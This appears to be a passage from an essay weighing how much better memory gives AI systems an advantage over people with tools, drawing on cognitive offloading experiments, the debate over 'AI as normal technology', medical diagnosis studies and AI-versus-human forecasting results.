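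Paper stores the contract perfectly, but the lawyer still has to read the clauses and hold them in mind to compare them. If the contract has 1,000 clauses and each comparison takes her ten seconds, comparing all 499,500 pairs will take about 35 working weeks. The difference in speed is therefore real. But a PC can overwrite its RAM without comparing anything, so the reply doesn't resolve the doubt about working with many ideas at once. Attention in language models is a better answer because it relates stored items to one another, although interference limits how well it does this.

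A commenter in another online discussion described losing working memory in a stroke. The commenter could still manage simple problems but lost track as soon as a problem had a second level, such as a clause that depends on a definition that depends on a schedule. The drop in ability felt out of proportion to the added complexity. About two weeks into recovery, the commenter reinvented the idea of a list and "suddenly became indescribably smarter".

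This is an anecdote, and a stroke can damage several abilities at once. But the anecdote is consistent with the experiments in which people reason worse when a second task occupies their working memory. It also suggests that a very simple tool can make up for much of a severe loss. It doesn't show how much a better tool would help someone whose working memory is intact and who has used lists since childhood.

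### Experiments on writing things down

Psychologists use the term cognitive offloading for relying on something outside the head, such as a note or a phone, to reduce how much a person has to remember. Experiments show that it helps but also has a drawback.

In 2015 Benjamin Storm and Sean Stone had people study one computer file and then another. People who could save the first file before opening the second remembered more of the second. The benefit disappeared when saving was unreliable, and when the first file contained too little to interfere with the second. So a record that people trust can reduce how much earlier information interferes with remembering new information.

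People are not very good at judging when they need a record. Evan Risko and Timothy Dunn gave people a short-term memory test and let them write the items down. They wrote more when there were more items, but they often wrote even when it didn't measurably help.

Relying on an external record can leave people remembering less later. In experiments published in 2021, Sandra Grinschgl, Frank Papenmeier and Hauke Meyerhoff had people copy patterns on a screen. When looking back at the original took more effort, people relied more on their own memory. They did worse at copying but remembered the patterns better in a surprise test afterwards. Knowing that a test was coming allowed people who had to rely on the screen as much as possible to avoid this memory disadvantage almost entirely.

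The loss matters because experts rely on the chunks they have built up. A junior lawyer who always lets software find the notice clause may never build the chunks that would help her read a contract the software handles badly.

None of these experiments tested whether notes let people relate more things at once. Halford's participants failed on five-way interactions even though they could see all the data, so notes probably help with such problems only when people use the notes to break them into parts.

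### Narayanan and Kapoor on people who use AI

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think unaided people are the wrong standard for judging AI. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they argue that power, the ability to change one's environment, matters more than intelligence, and that people have always used technology to increase their power. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than "people acting with the help of AI".

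They also expect few real tasks to leave much room above human performance. Chess is an exception, they say, because human thought is slow. They grant that a person paired with a chess program can hardly do better than accept its moves. In many other fields, they think, most of the remaining error comes from chance and nobody can remove it. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, particularly when those people work in teams with simple automated tools, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

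*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, objects that the comparison with people using AI is "approximately true by construction". If a person can always accept the AI's answer, then the pair can do at least as well as the AI, however good the AI becomes. A more informative measure is

**the person's contribution = score of the pair − score of the AI alone**

In chess, a human partner no longer improves a computer's play. After losing to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, Garry Kasparov promoted a form of chess in which people and computers play as teams, and until at least 2017 he argued that such teams beat the best computers. According to the reply to that argument, the human partner became useless around 2013.

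People can even make the result worse, because they sometimes overrule a better answer from the AI. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, the person and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. They tended to do better together than either did alone when the person was better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

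Narayanan and Kapoor's standard is reasonable for asking what a company or a government can achieve with AI, but it fits the catastrophe argument that Danaher examined less well. That argument is about an AI that works against people, so their tools include their notes, ordinary software and any other AI they have good reason to trust, but not that AI.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* illustrates the room above human performance with protein structure prediction, where it says people were stuck at about 40% accuracy before DeepMind's AlphaFold reached about 90%. The example is strong because those researchers already had computers and colleagues. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, an earlier reply, accepts that some error is irreducible but sees "no reason to place this at the human level". The best forecasters were once professional pundits, then individuals whom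 the psychologist Philip Tetlock picked out by their records, then teams of such people with software. An observer at any of those stages could have mistaken the current best for the limit.

By November 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor had shifted their emphasis to how slowly people and organizations change. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think this slow change will set the pace of its effects. AI may find new drugs much faster, for example, but clinical trials will still take years unless regulators and researchers find ways to speed them up. They also see a "growing chasm" between tasks with easily checked answers and open-ended ones, and report that expert reviewers rejected research papers written by leading AI agents.

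This position is easier to defend than the one about a ceiling near human level, since it doesn't depend on how well people do at any particular task. It also bears directly on memory, because a machine that remembers every past drug trial still has to wait for the results of the next one.

### Expertise, feedback and noise

Kaj Sotala's 2012 survey listed the advantages of digital minds. His later paper, *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, looks more closely at human experts and describes expertise as having the right mental representations. Experts mostly recognize the situation, whereas novices have to reason through the options and often still do badly because they don't know what is relevant.

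One of his examples is a fire lieutenant whose crew was spraying water on what looked like an ordinary kitchen fire. The water had little effect, the room was too hot for a small fire, and it was strangely quiet. The lieutenant felt that something was wrong and ordered everyone out, and then the floor collapsed into a burning basement he hadn't known about. He had noticed only a few facts, but he had a good idea of what a kitchen fire should be like, which a larger working memory would not have given him.

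Such knowledge comes from practice with feedback. Sotala cites a comparison of professions by James Shanteau, in which weather forecasters, chess masters and livestock judges perform well, while stockbrokers, court judges and clinical psychologists perform badly. Weather forecasters face the same task repeatedly and soon find out whether they were right. In some of the professions that perform badly, people with decades of experience are not much better than beginners. Likewise, a machine that remembered ten thousand contracts but never learned which of them ended in court would not know which clauses cause disputes.

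Noise sets another limit. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors in the starting measurements grow roughly exponentially. If errors double every T days, and a forecast is useless once its error has grown from e to E, then

**useful range = T × log₂(E / e)**

Suppose a forecast's error doubles every two days and the forecast fails once its error has grown a hundredfold. The forecast is then useful for about 13 days. Measurements twice as precise would add only two days. Doubling the range to 27 days would take measurements a hundred times as precise, and a better memory can't supply those if nobody took them.

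Sotala thinks AI could still improve substantially on human intelligence. He argues that prediction has limits, but that nothing implies people are close to them. How close people are to those limits has to be measured separately for each kind of task.

### Diagnosing hard medical cases

Diagnosis should favor a machine with a large memory, because a doctor has to combine symptoms, history and test results and compare them with many diseases. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) describes a study, published in *Science*, in which a system called MAI-DxO and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were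 80% and 47%.

This test is fairer than an early version that Microsoft released in 2025, because the physicians could use reference materials. Physicians in the early version had no books, search engines or colleagues, and got about 20% right. The references may explain the rise to 36%, but the two versions may also have differed in their cases and physicians.

Even so, a real doctor has more than references. These supply facts about a disease once the doctor has thought of it, much as a search function helps the lawyer only once she suspects a conflict. For a case this hard, a hospital would also call in specialists. The study shows a large advantage over individual generalists with books, but it doesn't show how large the advantage would be over a good hospital team.

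It is also unclear how much of the advantage comes from memory, or from which kind. The gap was 47 percentage points on the very hard cases and 33 on the typical ones. Part of the lead may come from crystallized knowledge, since the journal's cases often involve rare diseases. Keeping every finding in view may also help. Researchers could measure this effect by running the same model on the same cases with the early findings reduced to a short summary.

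Giving doctors the AI doesn't automatically close the gap. In a 2024 randomized trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues, 50 physicians diagnosed written cases using their usual resources, and half of them could also use GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. GPT-4 working alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. The model is now very old, and doctors have had two more years to learn when to trust such systems, but in this trial people clearly had access to a better tool and gained little from it.

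### Forecasting world events

Forecasting is a task with much more noise. A common measure of a forecast is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. If an event's real probability is p and the forecaster says q, the expected score is

**p × (1 − p) + (q − p)²**

The forecaster can reduce only the second part. Suppose one team has a 60% chance of winning a match. A perfect forecaster says 60% and scores 0.24 on average. Someone who knows nothing says 50% and scores 0.25, so perfect judgment improves the score by only 0.01. If the team's chance is 95%, the scores are 0.05 and 0.25, and the improvement is 0.20.

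However, nobody knows the real probabilities of world events. Events that look random to one forecaster may be predictable to another with more information, so the size of the first part is uncertain.

The forecasting website Metaculus has compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots. This is close to the test that Narayanan and Kapoor proposed. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bots' average score per question relative to the professionals. A negative score means the professionals did better.

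| Season | Bot team's score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The summer result was a statistical tie. If the teams were equally good, luck alone would produce a gap at least this large about 93% of the time. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot. Professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine a season earlier.

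A team of all 274 bots scored 12.1 points below the professionals, far worse than the team of the ten best bots.

Other comparisons also put AI systems and people close together. De Neufville reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that the Forecasting Research Institute announced in July that AI agents were statistically indistinguishable from skilled forecasters on the institute's own test. De Neufville, who works with a company that builds such agents, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best people. AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026) that AI systems took the top two places in September in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and bots. Early in the summer, Metaculus forecasters had given a bot a 15% chance of winning.

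A tie could mean that both sides have reached the ceiling, or that the bots are on their way to overtaking people. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Astral Codex Ten, July 2026), the writer Scott Alexander treats this question as a test of Narayanan and Kapoor's whole view. If AI levels off near the best people, there may be something special about the human level. If it keeps improving, people should expect the same in other skills. He expected a decisive answer within two years.

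AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* (2026) disagrees about what a tie at forecasting would show, and considers it about as informative as a tie at a children's game of pure luck. Its author expects AI to become only slightly superhuman at forecasting but wildly superhuman at most other things, because most predictions resemble guessing next month's weather. He had helped test prediction markets on football, baseball and film revenues, and found them barely better than polls or very simple statistical models. He seems right about a tie, but a clear win for AI would still be strong evidence that forecasting ability isn't capped at the human level.

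An AI that is only as accurate as people can still be much faster and cheaper. Alexander asked one AI forecaster how likely it was that Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. It gave a 7% chance after five minutes, citing 212 sources, for $8. A second AI gave 8.8%, and a skilled human forecaster gave 5% to 10%. Hiring a team of such forecasters can take weeks and cost tens of thousands of dollars. The first AI could take in far more sources than a person would read for one question, but its estimate was much the same.

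### What memory alone says about size and timing

A forecaster can't estimate the size of a machine's advantage just from knowing that its memory will be far better than people's, because the advantage also depends on two other quantities.

**advantage from memory = room above people with their tools × share of that room that memory can fill**

On the very hard medical cases, physicians with references left 64 percentage points of room for improvement, assuming that every case can be solved. If better memory could fill a quarter of that room, which is a guess, the advantage would be 16 points. In the match with a 60% favorite, the advantage could not exceed 0.01 on the Brier score even if memory filled all the room. Tests like Microsoft's and Metaculus's measure the room for improvement, at least roughly, but hardly anyone has measured how much of it better memory could fill.

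Even without those measurements, it is reasonable to expect memory to help most when the relevant facts are already on record, there are too many for people to compare, and mistakes soon become obvious. Contract review fits this description well, but election forecasting does not, because much of what decides an election happens after the forecast.

Memory is an even poorer guide to when AI will match people. Google announced a model with a million-token context window in February 2024, yet the bot team was still 20 points behind the professionals in the second quarter of 2025. A year later the gap had almost disappeared, though a million tokens was still the usual size. Better use of the window may have contributed, but its size can't explain the change. A forecast of parity based on window size would have been about two years too early.

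The advantage also depends on who has the system. If only the supplier's lawyers can search every pair of clauses, they may slip in a term that the other side never notices. Once both sides have the same system, neither has much advantage over the other, but both do better work than lawyers without it.

Whether people could check such a machine depends on what it tells them. If it reports that page 40 conflicts with page 410, the lawyer can read the two clauses and decide within minutes, although finding them took half a million comparisons. But she can't confirm that the contract has no other conflicts without repeating the search. She could have a second system repeat it, but if both systems have learned to overlook the same kind of conflict, their agreement will reassure her more than it should.
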